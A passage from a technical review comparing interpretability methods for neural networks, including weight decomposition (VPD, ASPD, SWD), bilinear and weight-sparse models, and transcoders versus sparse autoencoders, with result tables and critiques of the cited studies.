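| VPD + local | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

ASPD's subcomponents are clearly easier to recognise than VPD's here, and they overlap less. On Gemma-2-2B, the average overlap between the tokens that activate two subcomponents was 0.03 for ASPD and 0.44 for VPD, on a scale from 0 to 1.

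The editing results are less impressive in absolute terms. On Qwen3-8B, only 5.3% of the change from an ASPD edit fell on the target latent, compared with 5.0% for the transcoder and 2.0% for VPD. The measure also covers only tokens where the target is active. Subtracting a subcomponent from the weights removes it on every token, including those where ASPD had switched it off, so an edit could do harm on tokens where the target is inactive without lowering its score.

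### Does VPD fail in larger models?

Cao and colleagues conclude that VPD produces uninterpretable parts and edits poorly in larger models. The table supports this for the runs they tried, but several of their choices probably put VPD at a disadvantage.

A VPD subcomponent counted as active whenever its importance was above 0. Raising this threshold to 0.1 increased VPD's interpretability score on GPT-2 small from 0.37 to 0.53, about the same as the transcoder's. On the larger models, plain VPD stayed near chance, at 0.22 and 0.26. Adding the local loss raised the score to 0.38 on Gemma-2-2B, above the transcoder's 0.29, and to 0.34 on Qwen3-8B.

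Cao and colleagues also used the same loss weights for VPD on all three models, with a penalty on importances that was a twentieth of that in VPD's main experiment. For the larger models, their importance predictor had five layers of width 1,024, compared with eight layers of width 2,048 in the original. The search for damaging masks still took only three steps, although the larger models are far deeper than VPD's four-layer model. They tried adjusting the penalty automatically to reach the intended sparsity, but this didn't help. They don't report the reconstruction error under adversarial masks, which Bushnaq and colleagues treat as the main sign of whether a decomposition has worked.

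Another result suggests that model size isn't the whole explanation. When Cao and colleagues trained the transcoder to tolerate random removals of its inactive parts, its interpretability score, at least with the settings they used, fell about as much on GPT-2 small (from 0.54 to 0.18) as on the larger Qwen3-8B (from 0.60 to 0.22). They left this requirement out of ASPD, though they still think it could be valuable because it discourages feature splitting.

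So VPD did not work well on single matrices in these larger models, but this doesn't show that it can't be made to work. The experiments also don't separate the effect of model size from the effects of depth and matrix type, since all three differ between the models.

### Does ASPD still find circuits first?

ASPD finds features and circuits together. The weights affect the read and write directions, but the SAE loss helps determine when each subcomponent is active, so the problems with SAEs can return. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, an SAE may learn one latent for each of the four kinds of object. ASPD could likewise learn four matching subcomponents, even if the matrix has one part for colour and another for shape.

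For the attention output matrix, the encoder reads the residual stream after the matrix has written to it, so the matrix's own output helps determine which subcomponents count as active. This is a reasonable way to describe what the matrix wrote, but it is further from identifying what triggered the mechanism.

Cao and colleagues have the encoder read the residual stream because, when it read only the matrix's input, many subcomponents were active on just a few unrelated tokens. They assume that if the matrix doesn't use a feature, the matching subcomponent will have small weights. The weights would then partly correct the choice of features, but they wouldn't merge the four subcomponents in the example.

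They also applied ASPD to all of GPT-2 small and examined a well-studied prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads involved. In one of them, the second "John" attends to "went", the token after the first "John". ASPD attributed this mainly to a query subcomponent that responds to names and a key subcomponent that responds to tokens after names. Removing the pair from the weights eliminated this attention. In a later head, removing another pair greatly reduced how much the final "to" attends to the second "John".

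These results divide the known heads into more specific parts, and the edits show that those parts affect the attention patterns. But a key for "a token after a name" should respond to "and", which follows "Mary", as well as to "went", so the pair can't explain why the head attends to "went" rather than "and". Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no subcomponent for "the token after John", and that the many similar subcomponents for tokens after names might be a case of feature splitting.

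### Splitting a matrix into two sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training an importance predictor or an encoder. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), approximates a matrix $W$ as the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$ that consist mostly of zeros. For an input $h$, written as a row,

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (h\cdot a_i)\,b_i$$

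where $a_i$ is column $i$ of $A$ and $b_i$ is row $i$ of $B$. Each $i$ is a unit that reads along $a_i$ and writes along $b_i$. SWD minimises the average of $\|hW-hAB\|^2$ on a sample of activations, with a fixed limit on the total number of non-zero entries in $A$ and $B$.

The algorithm starts with one factor as the identity matrix and the other as a rescaled copy of $W$ with its smallest entries set to zero. It then holds one factor fixed, solves a least-squares problem for the other, and sets all but the largest entries of the result to zero. It alternates between the two factors in this way for 40 rounds on GPT-2 small and eight on the Qwen models. Finally, it fixes the positions of the non-zero entries and refits the values in one factor.

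For a 3,072 by 768 output matrix in GPT-2 small, SWD produces 768 units. In the main setting, the two factors together have half as many non-zero entries as $W$, and an average unit reads from about 1,344 neurons and writes to 192 dimensions of the residual stream. Such a unit is sparser than a transcoder latent, which connects to all 3,840 neurons and dimensions, but still has far too many connections to inspect by hand.

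SWD needs very little data. The table shows the change in next-token loss after each method replaces one MLP output matrix. The VPD variant used here is trained to reproduce the matrix's output and has no adversarial search.

| Model | Method | Tokens used | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | SWD | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2 small | Transcoder, 12,288 latents | 2.05 million | 0.0010 |
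| GPT-2 small | VPD variant | 4.19 million | 0.0009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWD | 2,048 | −0.0004 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Transcoder, 24,576 latents | 134 million | 0.0004 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | VPD variant | 200 million | 0.0018 |

Yan and colleagues also ran VPD with its original output-based loss. On GPT-2 small, it never matched the other methods' accuracy, even after training on 1.6 billion tokens. This independently supports Cao and colleagues' view that the final output is a poor training signal for a single matrix. But replacing one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model is an easy test, since the rest of the model is unchanged. Also, the token counts measure data, not computing time.

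SWD can also work without any text, by approximating the entries of $W$ directly. With a quarter as many non-zero entries as $W$, this version had a relative error of 0.366 in the weights, compared with 0.415 for the version that uses activations. But the version that uses activations preserved the model's predictions better.

To find circuits, Yan and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task, kept the top ones, and set the others to their average values or to zero. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, with the other units set to zero, a sparser SWD split needed 12,303 connections to preserve the full preference for correct years, while a transcoder with 3,072 latents needed 184,320. Much of this fifteenfold gap comes from how each method defines a unit. The transcoder used 48 latents with 3,840 connections each, about three times as many units as the SWD split,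 which used roughly 16 units of average size.

SWD's advantage was less consistent when the methods replaced a whole MLP layer, as transcoders normally do. SWD often needed fewer connections, but in several comparisons the transcoder needed as few units.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small (which stores the query, key and value weights in one matrix per layer) was harder. The next-token loss was 3.90 at first. The researchers then trained the factors' non-zero values on 16 million tokens of text, which reduced the loss to 3.44. They trained the factors to predict the next token rather than to match the original weights or outputs, so the resulting model may compute some things differently from GPT-2 small.

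There is little evidence so far that SWD's units correspond to features. Yan and colleagues had a language model label six units from the greater-than circuit, and four of the labels involved numbers, quantities or measurements. But the labels came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and most of the published excerpts are about lobsters and contain many lengths, depths and years. Units with no special connection to numbers could easily get such labels from this text.

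SWD also has a problem with superposition because it normally uses no more units than the matrix's smaller dimension, so it can't give each of the three features in the triangle example its own unit. And its sparsity depends on the coordinate axes, which are arbitrary in the residual stream. Rotating the stream would change how many dimensions a unit writes to.

### What each method requires of its parts

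The methods have different ideas of a good part, which makes their scores hard to compare.

| Method | Parts sum to the weights | What is sparse | Unused parts removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD and VPD | Yes, almost exactly | The parts used on each token | Required in any combination |
| ASPD | Not required | The parts used on each token | Not required |
| SWD | Approximately | The connections of each part | No parts count as unused |

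In the earlier network with a single weight of 2, ASPD could use one part of the weight for some inputs and another part for the rest, which is the lookup-table problem that VPD's removal test is meant to prevent. SWD can't do this because all its units act on every input. It could split the weight into 0.5 and 1.5, but nothing would favor that split over 1 and 1, and neither part could be removed without changing the output.

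ASPD and SWD need less compute than VPD largely because they drop the requirement that makes VPD so compute-intensive. Their results on models with 8 and 27 billion parameters each cover one matrix, and the largest model that either method has decomposed in full is GPT-2 small. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues report searching for damaging ways to remove the parts they found, so we don't know whether circuits built from those parts would withstand such removals better than the six-part circuit for "her".

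## Can a network be built so that its circuits can be read from its weights?

The methods described so far try to disentangle a network that has already been trained. Researchers can also choose an architecture or a training rule that makes the weights easier to read. The two main approaches are removing the nonlinearity inside the MLP and forcing most of the weights to be zero. Both produce unusual networks, so the findings may not apply to ordinary ones.

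### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP that multiplies each neuron's two readings without first applying a nonlinearity to either. It computes $P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) developed a method for interpreting them from their weights in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*.

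Suppose we want to know what makes the layer write along some output direction. If neuron $a$ has read directions $w_a$ and $v_a$ and writes an amount $c_a$ along that direction, the total is

$$\sum_a c_a\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x) = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_a c_a\, w_a v_a^\top$$

Replacing $Q$ with the average of itself and its transpose leaves this total unchanged and makes $Q$ symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$, which are directions that it only stretches or flips, by factors $\lambda_i$ called eigenvalues. The total then becomes

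$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is therefore a read direction, and it can be found without any text or images. There are no thresholds, so the same formula applies to every input.

As a two-dimensional example, take a single neuron that outputs $x_1x_2$. Its symmetric matrix has entries of ½ off the diagonal and zeros on it. The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue ½, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue −½, so

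$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The input $(1,1)$ gives $1 - 0 = 1$, while $(1,0)$ gives $\tfrac14-\tfrac14 = 0$. For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron detects whether both features are present. A layer with two neurons, one for each square, would have different weights but the same $Q$ and the same eigenvectors. The eigenvectors therefore don't depend on how training divided the computation among neurons.

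The eigenvectors must be perpendicular, like the directions from SVD, so they can't separate features in superposition. Squaring also removes the sign, so $(-1,-1)$ gives 1 as well. Adding biases to the two readings lets the layer distinguish such inputs.

### What the eigenvectors show in images and text

Pearce and colleagues first trained small classifiers with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In these classifiers, each output direction corresponds to a class. For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of the digit, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, many eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between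 trouser legs.

When Pearce and colleagues trained digit classifiers of the same size several times, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs. VPD's read directions matched much less closely between runs, but VPD was applied to a language model, which is a far harder case.

The eigenvectors also revealed a weakness in a network trained without added noise. Some had large values at pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost always blank. The researchers used these eigenvectors to design a pattern that changes only those pixels, and it caused more errors than random patterns did.

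In a deeper language model, the output of a middle layer has no predefined directions to explain. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from SAEs, so the read directions come from the weights, but the choice of what to explain depends on text. The method is therefore less circuits-first in language models than in image classifiers.

Pearce and colleagues' main example, which they say they cherry-picked, comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One SAE latent is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Activating it takes both a negation latent and a latent that favours negative words, since either one alone has little effect. This circuit has the same form as the two-dimensional example, and the latent's matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Their two eigenvectors alone predict the latent's activation with a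 correlation of 0.66.

They also tested many latents in three models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector predicted a latent's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most latents. These figures cover only the tokens where the latent is active, so they don't show how often the eigenvectors would wrongly predict activity on other tokens. In a separate test on the largest model, training the SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAE's reconstruction error barely changed.

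### Larger bilinear models

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as standard gated MLPs. On the children's stories, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with a gated MLP after training on the same amount of data, and almost no difference after the same training time. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function meant to close the remaining gap while keeping the weights readable.

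Attention has its own nonlinearity, the softmax that turns scores into attention weights. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, replaced it with the product of two sets of scores. Models with about 500 million parameters needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. Smaller models did much worse, and the new attention had extra parameters, so Riggs estimates the true difference at anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better.

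If every layer is of this kind, the whole network is a polynomial, and researchers can compare two networks using only their weights. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (*When Are Two Networks the Same?*, 2026) define a similarity score that equals 1 only if two networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor. To test it, they added a backdoor to a classifier of photographed digits by training it to label any image stamped with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images did not reveal the backdoor, but the similarity score detected it and showed which class it affected.

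The score still makes some assumptions about the input, since it equals the average agreement between the networks' outputs on Gaussian noise. It also requires an earlier copy of the network to compare against, and it shows that a function has changed without explaining the new mechanism.

### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept the usual kind of MLP but restricted its connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of non-zero weights over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become non-zero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Since each neuron has so few connections, it is harder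 for the network to spread a concept over many neurons, and most of the entries where interference weights could appear are zero.

The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node set to its average value. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a task's circuit from an otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged its performance on that task.

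The circuit for closing quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. Its query at the final token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the other neuron's signal from there. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

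This circuit explains why the head attends where it does, which attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns can't do. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them, so a researcher could plausibly find the circuit without starting from the task.

More complex circuits are harder to find this way. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues' explanation covers six channels with 283 connections and leaves out other parts with 1,217 more. They still used it to predict correctly that the full model would fail to close nested lists properly when the lists were long enough, because a long list dilutes the average.

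The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are designed for dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. Sparse Weight Decomposition, which splits a dense matrix into two sparse factors, is an attempt to get similarly sparse connections without training a sparse model.

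### Are the small circuits faithful, and are they simpler?

Counting connections can make a sparse network look simpler than it is. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers and compared the circuits for single classes. The circuits had about three and nine times fewer weights than in the original network, roughly in line with the number removed overall, but slightly more nodes. Zhang's networks were far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' and started out dense, so this doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' result, and 12 nodes is still a small number. But the 16-fold figure may overstate how much less a person has to understand.

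Faithfulness is a more serious problem. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small two-layer models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits, this time counting nodes. Drori also used the same pruning method to find a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to follow "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for predicting the correct pronoun, so the pruning had evidently assembled a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

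Other circuits did real tasks by the wrong method. In one, a head that attended mainly to the name in the full model attended equally to every token. The six-part VPD circuit for "her" had the same fault. On another task, Drori pruned a model 100 times using sentences with one male and one female name, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Many of the circuits chose the gender opposite to the second name. They failed when both names had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those cases right.

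Normalisation is part of the explanation. Removing most nodes makes the activations smaller, and the final normalisation step then amplifies whatever is left. When Drori fixed the normalisation scales at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Drori also set removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. The results are evidence against this way of extracting circuits, but Drori notes that they provide little evidence about sparse training itself.

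### When a single weight matters

If the weights are readable, we shouldn't need to choose a task and prune the network to interpret them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by looking for the inputs on which a single weight matters. By Sharkey's definition, these inputs are the weight's feature.

The procedure sets one MLP weight to zero, runs the model on a body of text, and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, receives these tokens with a little surrounding text and writes about 100 short Python functions, each meant to predict where the weight matters. For example, one function might return true on any two-digit number.

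To score a function, the researchers restore the weight only on tokens where the function returns true, then only on tokens where it returns false. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it where the function is false lowers the loss to 2.008, that recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and $1 - 0.2$, or 0.8. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and returns true on no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens is needed because a function that always returns true would recover the whole effect without explaining anything about the weight.

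A function may fit chance patterns in the text it came from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also scored it on new text. Their strictest test uses ten further samples and requires a reliably high average score. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that pass.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
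| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. Drori's two models are the best comparison because they were trained on the same stories. They differ widely on the strictest test, but even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights fail it.

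The test itself probably causes some of those failures. The functions use only nearby tokens, so they can't express "inside an open quotation" or "refers to a person". The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Dense models are also at a disadvantage because removing one of their weights usually changes very little, which makes the scores noisy. But sparse models did better even when the weights compared had effects of similar size.

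Single weights can be more specific than neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two- or three-digit numbers. The descriptions of these weights cover when each one matters, but not what it contributes to the result.

### What carries over to ordinary models

The low pass rates for dense models suggest that a single weight is the wrong unit for analyzing them, as superposition would predict. They don't show that dense models lack readable mechanisms. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply the same test to better units, such as the parts that weight decomposition finds.

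Further training can convert an ordinary model into a bilinear one. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removed the nonlinearity from its gated MLPs over 400 million tokens of training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept the nonlinearity. However, they report only the loss, and the retraining may have changed the circuits someone would want to read.

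The evidence linking sparse models to dense ones is mostly behavioural. Sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models with different random starting values do. The long lists that cause errors in the sparse model's bracket circuit also cause errors in dense models of similar ability. The researchers found this weakness by reading the sparse circuit, so the shared errors suggest that dense models use a similar mechanism, but a different mechanism could fail on the same lists.

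Gao and colleagues also tried to link the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. "Bridges" between them translate each model's activations into the other's before every layer. Training rewards accurate translation and requires the predictions to stay the same when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. In a four-layer pair, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

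These two hand-picked cases show that the sparse model's signals correspond to directions that affect the dense model, but not that the dense model computes those directions in the same way. As Gao and colleagues note, each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The sparse model is also trained to match the dense model's activations and outputs, so the doubts about transcoders apply here too. The researchers suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take less compute than covering everything a large model does.

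## How do transcoders, weight decomposition and sparse autoencoders compare in direct tests?

Most comparisons of these methods replace part of a model with a given number of active units and measure how much the model's loss rises. The loss is easy to compare between methods, but the number of units isn't, because one method's units can be several times as large as another's and can affect more of the model.

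The four-layer model that VPD split has 768 residual stream dimensions and 3,072 neurons per MLP. A transcoder latent for this model has 768 numbers in its read direction and 768 in its write direction, or 1,536 in total. An SAE latent on an MLP's output is the same size. A cross-layer latent in the first layer has one read direction and four write directions, or 3,840 numbers. A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix also has 3,840, but it covers only one of the MLP's two matrices. The table shows the count for each method, assuming 20 active units in every layer or, for VPD, in every matrix.

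| Method | Units per layer or matrix | Units that contribute to each MLP output | Active weights in all four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 20 | 20 | 122,880 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 20 | 50 on average | 215,040 |
| VPD | 20 | 40 | 614,400 |

Methods that tie on one count can therefore differ fivefold on another. Even the last column leaves out some computation. VPD's subcomponents still feed the MLP's original neurons, whereas a transcoder replaces those neurons' thresholds with its own. An SAE takes the MLP's finished output as its input, so its count omits the MLP's entire computation.

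### Sparse autoencoders against transcoders

The early comparisons gave conflicting results. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They looked for a pattern in the texts that activated each latent most strongly, without knowing which method it came from. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 16 of the 38 SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the 41 transcoder latents.

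They also compared the rise in loss at equal sparsity on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Transcoders did at least as well as SAEs, and their lead seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers had picked a learning rate that suited transcoders and used it for the SAEs too, because they lacked the compute to tune both.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found the reverse on Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs with the same number of active latents. They did not know why, but suggested that transcoders might work less well on larger models or gated MLPs, or that the newer JumpReLU activation might help SAEs more. They also listed other training differences and a possible mistake in their own transcoder code or the earlier SAE code. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still describes the published rankings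 as inconsistent.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) made a broader comparison in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They trained SAEs on MLP outputs, along with transcoders and skip transcoders, which add a dense matrix from input to output. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent from 40 examples and used the description in two tests. In "detection" it judged which texts activate the latent, and in "fuzzing" it judged whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activate it. Random guessing scores 50% on both. The table gives the fuzzing scores and the percentage rise in the studied model's loss, with a dash where they trained no plain transcoder.

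| Model | Active latents | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, transcoder | Fuzzing, skip | Loss rise, SAE | Loss rise, transcoder | Loss rise, skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
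| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

The methods ranked in the same order on detection scores. Descriptions of transcoder latents also lost accuracy more slowly than those of SAE latents as activations got weaker.

On Pythia-160M, plain transcoders increase the model's loss more than SAEs do, which matches the Gemma result. With a skip matrix, transcoders increase it less than SAEs do, but the number of active latents doesn't account for what the matrix computes. The plain transcoder's loss also got worse when it had twice as many active latents. That shouldn't happen if training goes well, so the exact size of the gap isn't reliable.

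The interpretability gap is about ten points on Pythia-160M, even without the skip matrix. Part of it may arise because transcoder latents read the MLP's input, while these SAEs read its output. Dunefsky and colleagues used an SAE on the MLP's input in their blind ratings to make the comparison fairer, and they found almost no gap. Nobody seems to have run the larger automated test with SAEs on both the MLP's input and its output. Scores of this kind are also about as high for networks with random weights, so they can't show that either method has found the model's own features.

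On other measures the two methods were close. Paulo and colleagues found that narrow latents absorbed cases from general ones about as often in transcoders as in SAEs, although these results were noisy. Classifiers that read a few latents were about as accurate with skip transcoders as with SAEs. Paulo and colleagues recommend skip transcoders over SAEs on MLP outputs, and say the only drawback is that skip transcoders, unlike SAEs, can't be trained directly on the residual stream.

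*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the comparison to FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. For the image and text streams at three depths, the researchers trained three SAEs and three transcoders with identical architectures and settings. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP output about as accurately as SAEs or slightly better in all six cases. Even when the two are equally accurate, transcoders are more useful for circuit work because SAEs can't trace connections through an MLP.

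### A network with known units

None of these tests can check the latents against the model's true features, because nobody knows what those are in an ordinary language model. *Sparse Transformer* therefore trained a five-layer model, whose units are known in advance, on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but on each token it keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the others to zero, so its output is always a sum of eight known write directions. The neurons are also easy to interpret. Descriptions of them predicted their activity with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss.

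The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active. For every true neuron, they found the latent with the most similar write direction and averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder's average was 52.6% higher than the SAE's, and its reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. They repeated the test with other sparsity rules, using three random starting points for each.

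| Sparsity rule | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Match to true neurons, transcoder | Match to true neurons, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| Four active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| Eight on average over a batch | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Eight active, nested dictionary | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

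The design of the network somewhat favours transcoders. A transcoder with eight active latents has the same form as the layer, so it could in principle copy the layer neuron by neuron. The researchers reply that the layer also suits SAEs, because every output is a sparse sum of fixed directions, and an SAE even receives as input the output it has to reconstruct. They add that the transcoder stayed ahead when its sparsity rule no longer matched the layer's.

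This reply is convincing for the write directions but less so for the choice of latents. The transcoder can pick the right eight latents with the same dot products that the layer uses. The SAE has to pick them out of a finished sum, in which 8,192 directions interfere with one another because they share 256 dimensions, as in the triangle example. One dot product per latent probably can't do this reliably, and allowing four or 16 active latents doesn't remove the interference.

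The result is therefore good evidence that transcoders are better than SAEs at finding sparse neurons in a layer made of them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary layers, where many neurons are active at once. The transcoder's average match was only 0.709, even under near-ideal conditions for it.

The researchers also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and used it to study how neurons come to mix features. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. Running SAEs and transcoders on the dense layer would be a harder and more realistic comparison, and the units it imitates are still known.

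### Transcoders against weight decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on their four-layer model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and plotted the rise in loss against the number of active units, counted in the three ways described at the start of this section. At a given level of sparsity, loss rose less with VPD than with either type of transcoder on all three counts, including active weights, where each VPD unit adds the most to the total.

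The methods were trained for different goals, which makes this result less decisive than it looks. VPD was trained to preserve the model's predictions, which the loss measures. The transcoders were trained to match each MLP's output, including any part that later layers ignore. They were also trained on only 500 million tokens, against about 13 billion for VPD. None of the counts include the large network that predicts VPD's importances, which gives VPD a further advantage. This network uses activations from every layer to select subcomponents, even in the first layer, while a transcoder latent depends on a single dot product with its own layer's input.

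The researchers therefore trained new transcoders to preserve the model's predictions, as VPD does. During training, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations altered by the errors of earlier transcoders. The choice would hardly matter if every transcoder copied its MLP faithfully. The table gives the rise in loss when the transcoders were tested on the same type of input they were trained on and when they weren't.

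| Method | Test matches training | Test differs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The matching test for the transcoders trained one at a time replaces a single MLP, and the other test replaces all four. VPD's figures cover all these conditions together. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern as per-layer ones.

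VPD's lead disappears when the transcoders are trained for the same goal. With 16 active latents per layer, transcoders trained on original activations raised the loss by 0.23, while VPD raised it by 0.42. But when the conditions changed, the transcoders did three to 20 times worse. They had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors. For example, if the first transcoder always writes a signal at 80% of its proper strength, a later one can learn to multiply that signal by 1.25. This gives the right result as long as the first transcoder stays in place, but if the signal arrives at full strength, the later one makes it 25% too strong.

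VPD avoids this partly because its masked matrices are still pieces of the original ones, and partly because its training masks random parts of random matrices, which creates conditions like those in each test. A transcoder trained on a similar mixture of conditions might also be stable. The brittleness doesn't apply directly to ordinary transcoders, because each is trained on a single MLP's output and so can't learn to compensate for the others.

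In the main text, Bushnaq and colleagues' heading for this comparison claims that VPD has a better tradeoff than transcoders. Their forum announcement, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, says only that VPD compares "somewhat favourably", and the matched test supports this weaker claim.

### Finding the intruder

Bushnaq and colleagues compared interpretability using intruder detection, the odd-one-out test described earlier, in which guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The test doesn't use a written description of the unit, so a badly worded description can't lower the score.

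VPD's scores were much lower when any importance above 0 counted as active than when only importances above 0.1 did. With the higher threshold, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the ordinary way and better than those trained to preserve predictions.

The researchers defend the threshold by pointing out that dropping the weak importances barely changes the loss. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring them in an explanation, but the comparison still isn't entirely fair because the transcoders had no such filter. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of transcoder latents also become less accurate for weak activations, so filtering out weak activations would probably raise the transcoders' scores too.

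### Counting split features

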